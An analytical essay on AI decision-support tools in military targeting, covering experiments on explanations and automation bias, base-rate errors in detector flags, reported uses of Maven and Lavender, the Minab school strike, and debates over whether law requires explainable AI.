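### Labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of role players walking towards the soldiers or past them. Some role players carried a weapon, and others a camera or a phone. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

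Some clips included boxes and labels like those of an object-recognition tool. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision, so the trainees seemed to be judging the clips for themselves.

Trainees couldn't always rely on their own eyes. The published estimates imply that in the clearer version of one set of clips, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so ignoring the tool seems to have made their decisions worse.

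There are two reasons for caution. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The estimates are also imprecise. In the clearer version of the other set of clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed an effect as large as that of the role player's gender, which was 0.55 and statistically significant, so it doesn't show that the labels had no effect.

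The labels gave no reasons, but the boxes showed the trainees where to look. If the picture was clear enough, a trainee could compare the label with the object inside the box. Apparently, people don't always check what they're given, even when they can.

### When explanations do help

Fok and Weld collected the results of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies to see when explanations help. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

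| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Tasks | Better together than either alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but also without the explanations |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Most of the explanations in the first row listed or highlighted the features that had influenced the AI. Fok and Weld give two reasons why such explanations seldom expose a mistake. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. For example, it might label a film review positive and highlight the praise in it, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a person who rejects the answer because of it makes a mistake. Even a person who avoids this error still has to solve the problem themselves.

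The pattern in the table is striking, but it rests on the two authors' own judgment of which explanations allowed verification. Someone who knows that an explanation worked may be more inclined to call it verifiable. A better test would vary how easy an explanation is to check and see whether people's decisions change.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people in which a simulated AI recommended an exit from a maze and was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people who saw one accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, as did paying people more for correct answers.

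The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. This would explain why so many earlier explanations failed. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Many people didn't check the list because doing so takes about as much work as estimating the calories themselves.

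The same reasoning applies to the convoy officer. Suppose an unnoticed mistake by the tool does 50 units of harm and a check always finds it. Checking then prevents an average of 5 units of harm if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 unit if it is wrong 2% of the time. An officer who counts the time a check takes as equal to 3 units of harm should therefore check the first tool but not the second. If an explanation shortens the check so that its time counts as only half a unit, both tools are worth checking.

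This calculation also shows why people may become less watchful as a tool improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking less often is reasonable up to a point, but the officer may check less than she should because checking takes her own time and a mistake would harm the people in the convoy rather than her.

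The maze results support Fok and Weld's argument. Another of their examples is closer to a commander's problem. In it, a maze has three exits and the user has to decide which is nearest. Drawing the path to the recommended exit doesn't help much, because the user still has to find the other two paths. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would help. They haven't tested this, but the logic is sound. It also supports Cox's view that an explanation of a recommendation should compare it with the alternatives.

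### Evidence from doctors

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how experts use AI advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a saliency map, they were right 88.5% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the prediction alone.

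The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of them tested three kinds of explanation on 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The intensive care doctors' ratings give some reason to distrust these measures.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result. Explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but to keep the study short, the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was right. They acknowledge that wrong advice might have had a different effect.

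If an experimenter had tested the imaginary officers only on the 80 convoys with good advice, they would have been right 75% of the time with no explanation, 85% with the checkable explanation and 90% with the persuasive one. The persuasive explanation would have looked best, even though it led to 12 more wrong decisions than the checkable one over all 100 convoys.

People and machines often fail to combine their strengths, even when the model is good. Lushenko cites evidence, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, that such teams do worse than the better of the two would alone. They can still do better than the person would without help, as the neurosurgeons did. The comparison with the unaided person may be more relevant if a force keeps a human decision-maker for legal or moral reasons.

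### Why the findings differ

The results seem to conflict. Israeli personnel were wary of AI, Australian trainees seemed to ignore it, and doctors let it influence them strongly. But the experiments tested different things:

| Experiment | Participants | Did they see explanations? | Was some advice known to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Yes | Unclear |
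| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | No | Yes |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | No | Yes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 people solving mazes | Yes | Yes |

Only the maze experiments and the last CAMEL study clearly combined explanations with wrong advice. The maze experiments had nothing to do with war. The CAMEL study used agents with deliberate flaws, but its published summary gives no figures.

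The stakes explain part of the difference. Israeli personnel were most reluctant to approve the AI's strikes when collateral damage was high, and people in the maze experiment relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. The higher pay made the maze participants check more carefully for errors, but the Israeli personnel may simply have approved fewer strikes. An officer who rejects every recommended strike will avoid all the bad ones without being any better at recognising them.

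Expertise affects both whether people need advice and whether they can check it. A cadet who knows the aircraft can notice a wrong identification, and a neurosurgeon can judge whether a highlighted patch looks like a tumour. But experts can also be overconfident. The Australian trainees had practised shooting decisions but still judged wrongly on their own when the person held a camera.

How much time the operator has probably matters as well. A person with seven seconds to classify an aircraft can't read a paragraph of reasons. A short comparison, such as a 20% chance of attack with an escort and 30% without, is quick to read but takes a long time to verify. An explanation written for planning staff who have an afternoon to study it may therefore be useless to a gunner, even if both have the same question.

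It also matters whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. Participants in the aircraft experiment had to answer first, which may have made them less likely to follow the advice. People who see an AI's answer first tend to anchor on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tried to prevent this with measures such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted good advice less often, so on balance they did no better than people without an AI. The measures that participants liked least were also the ones that led to their best performance.

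Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. Fok and Weld discuss systems that present evidence for and against several options and let the person choose. This could suit a commander comparing courses of action, because the tool gives her no answer to simply accept. But it would take more time and effort, and a tired staff might treat whichever option the evidence seems to favour as the recommendation.

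### What these experiments can't show about combat

Most participants in these experiments knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Fear and exhaustion might make people rely on a tool more because checking is harder, or less because they fall back on their own habits. The *Vincennes* case shows that stress can lead a crew to reject a correct output, but one case can't show which effect is more common.

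People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. A participant who suspects that a study is about trusting machines too much can easily be more careful than usual. The Israeli results and the reports of operators who approved AI-suggested targets in seconds therefore don't refute each other.

In a headquarters, whether to follow the tool's advice also isn't entirely up to the individual. Commanders set rules for how many targets a staff should process, and officers learn what happens to colleagues who reject the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, any resulting error comes from the organisation's decision rather than the operator's bias. Better explanations wouldn't help much in that case, because the officer might see the mistake and still feel obliged to follow the advice.

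There is also a gap in the evidence on longer use. An officer who consults a tool thousands of times over several months and finds it right nearly every time might begin to check it only as a formality, as the review of consistently accurate automation suggests. The aircraft experiment gave each person ten cases, with advice that was wrong about half the time, so it provides little evidence of how she would respond to the tool's first serious mistake in six weeks.

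These experiments also concern advice that a tool gave. But automation bias can cause errors of omission too, in which the tool gives no warning, so the person doesn't look for danger. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design couldn't detect such errors. Attaching an explanation to each recommendation can't prevent them either. If the tool fails to flag the road where fighters are waiting, the officer gets no recommendation, and therefore no explanation to check.

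Researchers could close some of these gaps without putting anyone in danger. They could have a staff use a tool for several weeks of exercises, plant a few wrong recommendations, and randomly vary which explanations people see. They could also give some people false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made these by shuffling the reasons for an AI's insulin doses. They had experts check that the results made no medical sense, then showed them to doctors without saying the reasons had been shuffled. If officers decided the same way with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanations would not be affecting their decisions.

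## What can an operator check before acting?

A single recommendation usually contains several claims, and some are much easier to test than others.

### Five claims in one recommendation

Suppose a tool gives a commander this invented advice:

> Strike the vehicle behind the warehouse tonight. It is a rocket launcher. The fighters will probably use it against the supply depot this week. Destroying it would lower the chance of a rocket attack on the depot from 40% to 25% a night. That is worth the risk to the family living next door.

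The first sentence relies on an image, so the advice makes five claims in all. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Claim | What would test it | Who could do so | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data: the image shows this place today | The image's time and coordinates, or a second image | An imagery analyst with access to the original | Minutes |
| Identification: the vehicle is a launcher | A look from another angle or with another kind of sensor | A drone crew and an imagery analyst | Minutes to hours |
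| Forecast: the fighters will use it this week | The tool's record on similar forecasts | Intelligence staff or testers | Minutes to read the record, months to build it |
| Causal effect: destroying it lowers the risk by 15 points | A comparison of similar periods with and without strikes | Analysts with statistical training | Weeks to years |
| Value judgement: the benefit is worth the risk to the family | No test can settle it | The commander, with legal advice | Minutes to hours of thought |

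Nobody can test the causal effect tonight, so an operator can only ask where the 15 points came from and whether conditions have changed since. But the other claims depend on the identification. If the vehicle is a milk truck, destroying it won't prevent any rocket attacks, so an operator who disproves the identification needn't test anything else.

If the strike goes ahead, nobody will find out whether the fighters would have used the launcher. If commanders always follow a tool's advice, they therefore gather little evidence about whether its forecasts are accurate, so testers need cases in which no strike took place.

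Even the value judgement depends on the factual assumption that one family lives next door, and a drone crew may be able to see whether there are three.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

An operator is most likely to check the identification, but the figures on the screen can make it look far more reliable than it is. Suppose a detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. If 100 out of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the detector flags 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are right.

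In symbols,

P(launcher | flag) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles that are launchers:

| Share of vehicles that are launchers | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

The screen may still show "95% confident" beside every flag of this kind. A neural network learns its confidence scores from its training images. If half of those images showed launchers, 95% of its flags were right in training, so the score was accurate there. On a road where launchers are rare, the same image still gets that score, because nothing in it shows how rare launchers are.

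An operator who knows the base rate can correct the score. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (95% against 5%). Before the flag, the odds that a vehicle was a launcher were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%. Even a very clear picture that scored 99% on the training mix would only bring the odds to 99 to 99, an even chance.

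The low probability changes the advice because the strike lowers the nightly risk by 15 points only if the vehicle is a launcher. At 16%, the expected drop is 2.4 points. If the commander thinks the strike is justified only by an expected drop of at least 8 points, the vehicle has to be at least 53% likely to be a launcher. Legal duties may forbid a strike on such an uncertain identification, however large the expected drop. If a second sensor with the same error rates also identified the vehicle as a launcher, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the probability would rise to 78% and the expected drop to nearly 12 points.

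Few operators will do this calculation at night with a vehicle about to drive off. It would be simpler for the tool to display how often its flags have been right in the same sector, for example "32 of the last 200 flags here were launchers". To get that number, someone has to follow up the flags, including those that nobody struck.

### Copied reports, decoys and secrets

The second sensor helps only because it makes different mistakes. A second program that examines the same image will tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If it repeats all the correct flags and 80% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the probability that a flag is correct from 16% to only 19%.

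Written intelligence has the same weakness. Suppose one warehouse in five in a district stores rockets, and a report that a particular warehouse stores them is five times as likely if it does as if it doesn't. Three independent reports would make it 97% likely that the warehouse stores rockets. If a database entry, an intelligence summary and a map label all repeat one informant's claim, the probability is only 56%. A tool that lists all three as supporting evidence describes its inputs accurately, but the operator can't see that they come from a single source.

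An enemy can also manipulate the evidence. Suppose it puts 200 convincing decoys among the 10,000 vehicles, and both sensors flag a decoy as readily as a real launcher. Then 31% of the vehicles that both sensors flag are launchers, rather than 78%. A detector's test results won't show this drop unless the testers used decoys as good as the enemy's.

Secrecy can prevent a check that would otherwise take a minute. The convoy officer in the earlier example could not read the intercepts behind her tool's advice. Cohen's CNN report on the 2026 war with Iran, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said the Pentagon was increasingly restricting planning details that the services used to share. A partial remedy is to tell the operator how old a report is, what kind of source it came from and which other reports repeat it, without naming the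 source.

Operators may lack the skills to check evidence, which can matter as much as lacking the clearance to see it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional account of a strike, based on kinds of software that armed forces use. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence that a man belongs to the enemy's army. The evidence includes posts translated from a dialect she can't read, and the duty translator is unavailable. She skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the software's rating. The story shows how an operator can have links to every source and still be unable to check them, though it isn't evidence about any real tool.

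### What Maven's users see

The best-documented American tool is the Maven Smart System, planning software from Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Claude, Anthropic's language model, scanned and summarised documents for it.

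The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Neither account describes what reasons, if any, Maven displays beside a suggested target.

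It is also unclear how long people spend on each target. Albergotti writes that human reviewers look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, but that is the period for the whole review, not the time spent on each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that AI tools can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans always make the final decision.

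His forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. Checking each one for half an hour would take 230 hours a day, or 29 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a force that employs thousands of analysts, although some targets would need much longer. Checking is therefore feasible at this volume, and whether it happens depends largely on how many people commanders assign to it.

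The final decision also shows little about how much the operator checked beforehand. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to a congressional human rights commission in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the advice. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that it can be hard to reconstruct afterwards how a complex system produced a recommendation. If so, investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator could have caught a mistake.

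### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used two better-known tools in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender rates how likely a person is to be a militant. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

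The officers also said that staff had manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found about 90% of them correct. An operator needs this kind of figure rather than a confidence score, because it measures how often the tool's selections were right where it was being used. If the sample was typical, Lavender had wrongly selected about 3,700 of the 37,000 people.

A 20-second check for a man's voice or name would have caught few of those mistakes, because being male hardly distinguishes militants from other people. If eight in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, rejecting the women would raise the share of correct targets from 90% to about 92%.

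The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict about Lavender's purpose, but less about review than they seem to, since a busy unit can spend 20 seconds on a target even when the rules require an independent examination. Without records of the reviews, outsiders can't tell how often they were that short.

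The military said in 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the Gospel's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is reassuring only if the person reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's, or at least relies on different evidence.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. Many people immediately suspected that AI had chosen the target.

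The building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, that it had its own entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An American analyst recognised it as a school in about 2019, but the people who developed targets never found out. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst recorded the change in a tool that was not connected to the official target database.

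Staff reviewed the site several times after that without correcting the entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If each reviewer started from the old entry and did not look for evidence against it, the repeated reviews did very little to confirm it, just like the three reports that repeat one informant.

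The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission later concluded that the missile had hit its intended point of impact, the school building. The US government rejects the mission's report. If both findings are right, the missile hit the building it was aimed at, but that building had been wrongly identified as a target.

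Accounts of AI's role have changed over time. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built the target lists. The sources said the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The Washington Post reported at the time that it was unclear whether AI had contributed.

In October, Bloomberg reported more direct involvement by Maven, citing people who took part in the internal review. According to its report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.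 It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

Judging by the accounts, people probably made the original error and Maven passed it on as a recommendation. But the evidence for Maven's part comes from anonymous sources in one investigation, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. Nobody has shown that the strike depended on Maven, and a site already on a target list might well have been hit without it.

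Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible for the final weeks, when staff were handling very large numbers of targets. But the military had about seven years to act on the analyst's note, and for most of that time software was not adding time pressure.

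Suppose Maven had given as its reason that the target database listed the building as a Guard facility. This explanation would have been faithful to the system's reasoning, and although the listing was wrong, an operator could easily have checked it. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission called the school "clearly identifiable", and Albergotti notes that a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

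Showing the age of the evidence might not have been enough. According to The Decoder, the military's imagery was seven years old, but pictures from 2019 would already have shown the wall and probably the play area. A reviewer therefore needed both a newer photograph and a reason to look for signs of a school.

Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts in the military's databases warning that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The alerts were true and easy to understand, and acting on them would have meant re-examining the sites. This is strong evidence against the idea that operators mainly lack information. Warnings protect people only if someone has to resolve them before a strike can go ahead.

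### Searching for contradictions automatically

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

A public map is a useful check because it isn't copied from the military's database. Base rates are also much less of a problem here than for the launcher detector. Suppose 5 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and the software flags 4 of them along with about 10% of the others. Only 4% of its roughly 104 flags are right, which is far too few to justify a strike but enough to justify checking the flagged targets again. If each check takes ten minutes, the staff would find four serious mistakes in about 17 hours.

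The enemy can exploit this check by marking a weapons depot as a clinic on a public map, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look instead of automatically ruling out the target. The absence of a mismatch doesn't prove much where public maps are poor.

### Evidence for and against

Links to the sources help an operator who already doubts a recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a design meant to raise such doubts. The paper compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

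Most explainable AI explains why the machine's answer is right and the alternatives are wrong. Miller describes another approach, evaluative AI, in which the tool rules out unlikely options but doesn't recommend one. The user then picks a hypothesis, and the tool lists the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example of a skin lesion, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The lesion's colour and occasional bleeding are evidence for one of these, a common skin cancer, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness are evidence against it.

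For the building in Minab, such a screen might have looked like this:

| | Guard facility | School |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Entry in the target database; location beside a Guard base | Play area; separate entrances; the analyst's note from 2019; public listings |
| Evidence against | Wall between the building and the base | Former use by the Guard |

A reviewer would be very unlikely to approve the strike after reading this. But the tool would have needed access to the analyst's note, and someone would have had to suggest "school" as a hypothesis. A tool for reviewing targets should probably include the main kinds of protected building as hypotheses every time, whether or not the reviewer suspects one.

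Miller supports the design with research on how experts think. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it. This approach suits military staffs, who often start with a strong hunch.

However, the paper is a proposal and does not include a test of the complete design. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach will probably demand more mental effort. He recommends it for important, infrequent decisions that allow time to explore the options. Decisions about fixed targets on a list compiled over years fit that description quite well, but a decision about a launcher that may drive away in ten minutes does not.

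The format also has a weakness that Miller's example doesn't show. A reader may just count the items on each side. For the flagged vehicle, the list might have a detector's flag, a matching length and a suspicious parking place in favour, and only "launchers are rare here" against. But the rarity of launchers outweighs the flag, even though the flag is 19 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle. The tool should show how strongly each item counts, and group items that come from the same source.

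### Reversal points and warning signs

Neither links nor lists of evidence can tell the operator tonight whether the strike would really lower the risk by 15 points. Here it helps to state the point at which the advice reverses. For the vehicle behind the warehouse, the tool could add:

> This advice assumes the vehicle is at least 53% likely to be a launcher. One sensor has flagged it, which puts the probability at 16%. A strike needs independent confirmation.

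An operator can act on this without statistical training, and it shows the drone crew which check could change the decision. But it still assumes that the drop is 15 points. If the true drop were only 8 points, the recommendation would hold only if the vehicle were certain to be a launcher, so the tool should also show this second reversal point.

After a strike, the staff can watch for signs that the plan's causal assumption was wrong. The obvious sign is continued rocket attacks, but it takes surprisingly long to learn much from them. Suppose the commander is 80% sure that destroying the launcher cut the nightly risk of attack from 40% to 25%, and otherwise thinks it stayed at 40%. If the fighters then attack on three of the next five nights, the commander should still be about 60% sure that the strike worked, because three attacks in five nights are only 2.6 times as likely at a 40% risk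 as at a 25% risk.

Operators can usually check an estimate faster by watching the steps through which the action is supposed to work. If the estimate assumes that the fighters can't replace a launcher within a month, a new launcher on the road two days later disproves that assumption. The tool should list such signs before the strike, while nobody yet has a result to defend, and specify who will look for them. The monitoring also needs to last long enough, because a harmful effect may take a week or more to appear, as Mukaigawara and colleagues found in Iraq.

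Warning signs are useful for a plan that repeats the same kind of action, because the commander can stop before the tenth strike if the first few didn't work as expected. They can't undo the first strike, so for a single strike on a building, only checks made beforehand can prevent a mistake.

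## Should explanation be required, or is tested reliability enough?

Armed forces could require every tool to give reasons for its advice, or they could test each tool thoroughly and let people rely on it without an explanation. Relying on tests is defensible, since soldiers already depend on radars and medicines that few of them could explain.

### What official texts ask for

No treaty obliges military AI to explain itself. The official texts that come closest ask for different things, and most of them have no legal force:

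| Text | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Traceability: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation | Pentagon policy |
| US directive on autonomous weapons (2023) | Explainability, among other factors | Binds the Pentagon, but covers weapons rather than advice |
| NATO principles (2021) | "Explainability and Traceability" | Political commitment |
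| British principles (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Relevant people appropriately understand systems and their outputs | Internal defence policy |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Auditable methods and documentation, and trained users | Not binding |
| Red Cross position (2021) | A ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Recommendation to states |

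In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) lists the Pentagon and the Red Cross among the bodies that treat explainability as relevant. But the Red Cross wording is about a weapon's effects, which people can often predict without understanding its software.

NATO comes closest to asking for explanation outright. Its principle calls for systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", but leaves open what counts as appropriate. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), a post by the West Point law professor Scott Sullivan, argues that official interest has since faded. NATO's revised strategy repeated the principle but set no goals for explainability. The US-led Political Declaration doesn't mention explainability, and calls instead for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A commander couldn't use these to find out why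 a launcher detector flagged a particular vehicle, though an auditor could learn which images it was trained on.

Britain published its five ethical principles for AI in 2022 (Ministry of Defence, *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025*, 2025). The ministry also has a directive on "dependable AI", JSP 936. The 2022 policy accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, as long as the people responsible can audit either the system or its outputs. In effect, this lets testing substitute for explanation.

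The American principles remain in place, but the Pentagon's priorities have changed. In January 2026 it issued an AI strategy that emphasises speed. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, "Responsible AI" is still the department's approach to implementing the 2020 principles. The work is well behind schedule. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April and that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts were asking in November for more public information about the renamed Pentagon AI office.

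These shortages are a problem for both policies, because someone has to run the tests too.

### Does the law require reasons?

The laws of war are a firmer basis for requiring explanation because they are binding. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to choose methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders need reasons for the judgements these duties require.

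The Lieber Institute post argues that an opaque tool deprives commanders of those reasons. Deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, for example, requires an honest judgement based on all the relevant facts available, and a commander can hardly judge facts that only the software has. It is also difficult to verify a target without knowing what information the tool used and how it weighed it.

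The problem is worse when a tool weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The advantage of an attack depends on the wider campaign and changes as the campaign changes. Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. A tool that weighs the two without showing how therefore takes over a judgement that the law leaves to people.

This is a strong argument against tools that return only a verdict, but it doesn't show that the law requires an explanation of the model. Commanders can't inspect an informant's mind, but they have long acted on informants' tips after checking them against other evidence. Likewise, if a drone crew can see launch rails on a flagged vehicle, the commander has good reason to think it is a launcher, regardless of how the detector works.

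Suppose one tool reports "strike acceptable: 82%" without estimating the strike's harms or benefits, so the commander can't weigh them. Another estimates that the strike would kill between one and four civilians and lower the nightly risk of a rocket attack on the depot from 40% to 25%. She can weigh those deaths against that reduction in risk, even if nobody can trace how the software estimated the number of people in the house.

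A commander does need to know which evidence the tool has already used. In the earlier example, a detector's flag meant a 16% chance that the vehicle was a launcher. Suppose the detector had already used an intercepted radio call that is five times as likely near a launcher as elsewhere. If she didn't know this, she might count the call again as separate evidence and raise the probability to 49%. So there is a good case that the law requires disclosure of a tool's inputs and error rates, which is much less than explaining the model.

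How much the law demands also depends on what is feasible. If a tool can display its sources in a few seconds, a commander who never looks at them will have trouble defending the decision. If nobody knows how to explain a model, the lack of an explanation can't by itself be a breach, but choosing that model over a better-understood one might be.

The legal argument also applies only to operations that endanger civilians. Article 57 does not require an explanation of why a supply convoy needs an escort. The reason to want one in that case is that it may help the officer make a better decision.

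### Handlers, dogs and weapons

Wood argues that people who use a weapon mainly need to predict what it will do. Soldiers can safely use a missile that homes in on radar signals if they know when it works and when it doesn't. They don't need to be able to explain why it selected a particular target. Explanations are far more useful to engineers, who can use them to find and fix faults. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody can read an explanation until afterwards.

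Wood compares opaque AI to a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave and when it probably won't. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his dog, Buddy, including one for when Buddy thinks there might be food and one for when he knows there is. A stranger wouldn't learn much from being told that Buddy sniffs faster when he is sure, because the stranger doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

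Explanations could make armed forces careless. Commanders might move operators between systems with little training, assuming the software will explain itself. Officials might treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable. An explanation short enough to read in combat will also probably leave out some important factors.

This argument is persuasive for the weapons Wood mostly has in mind, but less so for planning tools. A handler learns from quick, repeated feedback because Buddy either finds the food or doesn't. An officer who escorts a convoy never learns what would have happened without the escort. Unlike a dog, a planning tool can also change overnight through a software update, which can make a year's familiarity with it useless.

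Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and test their systems extensively. That would be a safer assumption about the Pentagon if more of those ten posts had been filled. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports that, according to officials, Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely.

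Wood also discusses the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. He attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues describe nearly the opposite mistake. On either account, explaining the software's inner workings would probably not have helped. But the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while some of the crew reported that it was descending, so a clearer display of the climb might have helped.

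### Certifying tools as regulators certify drugs

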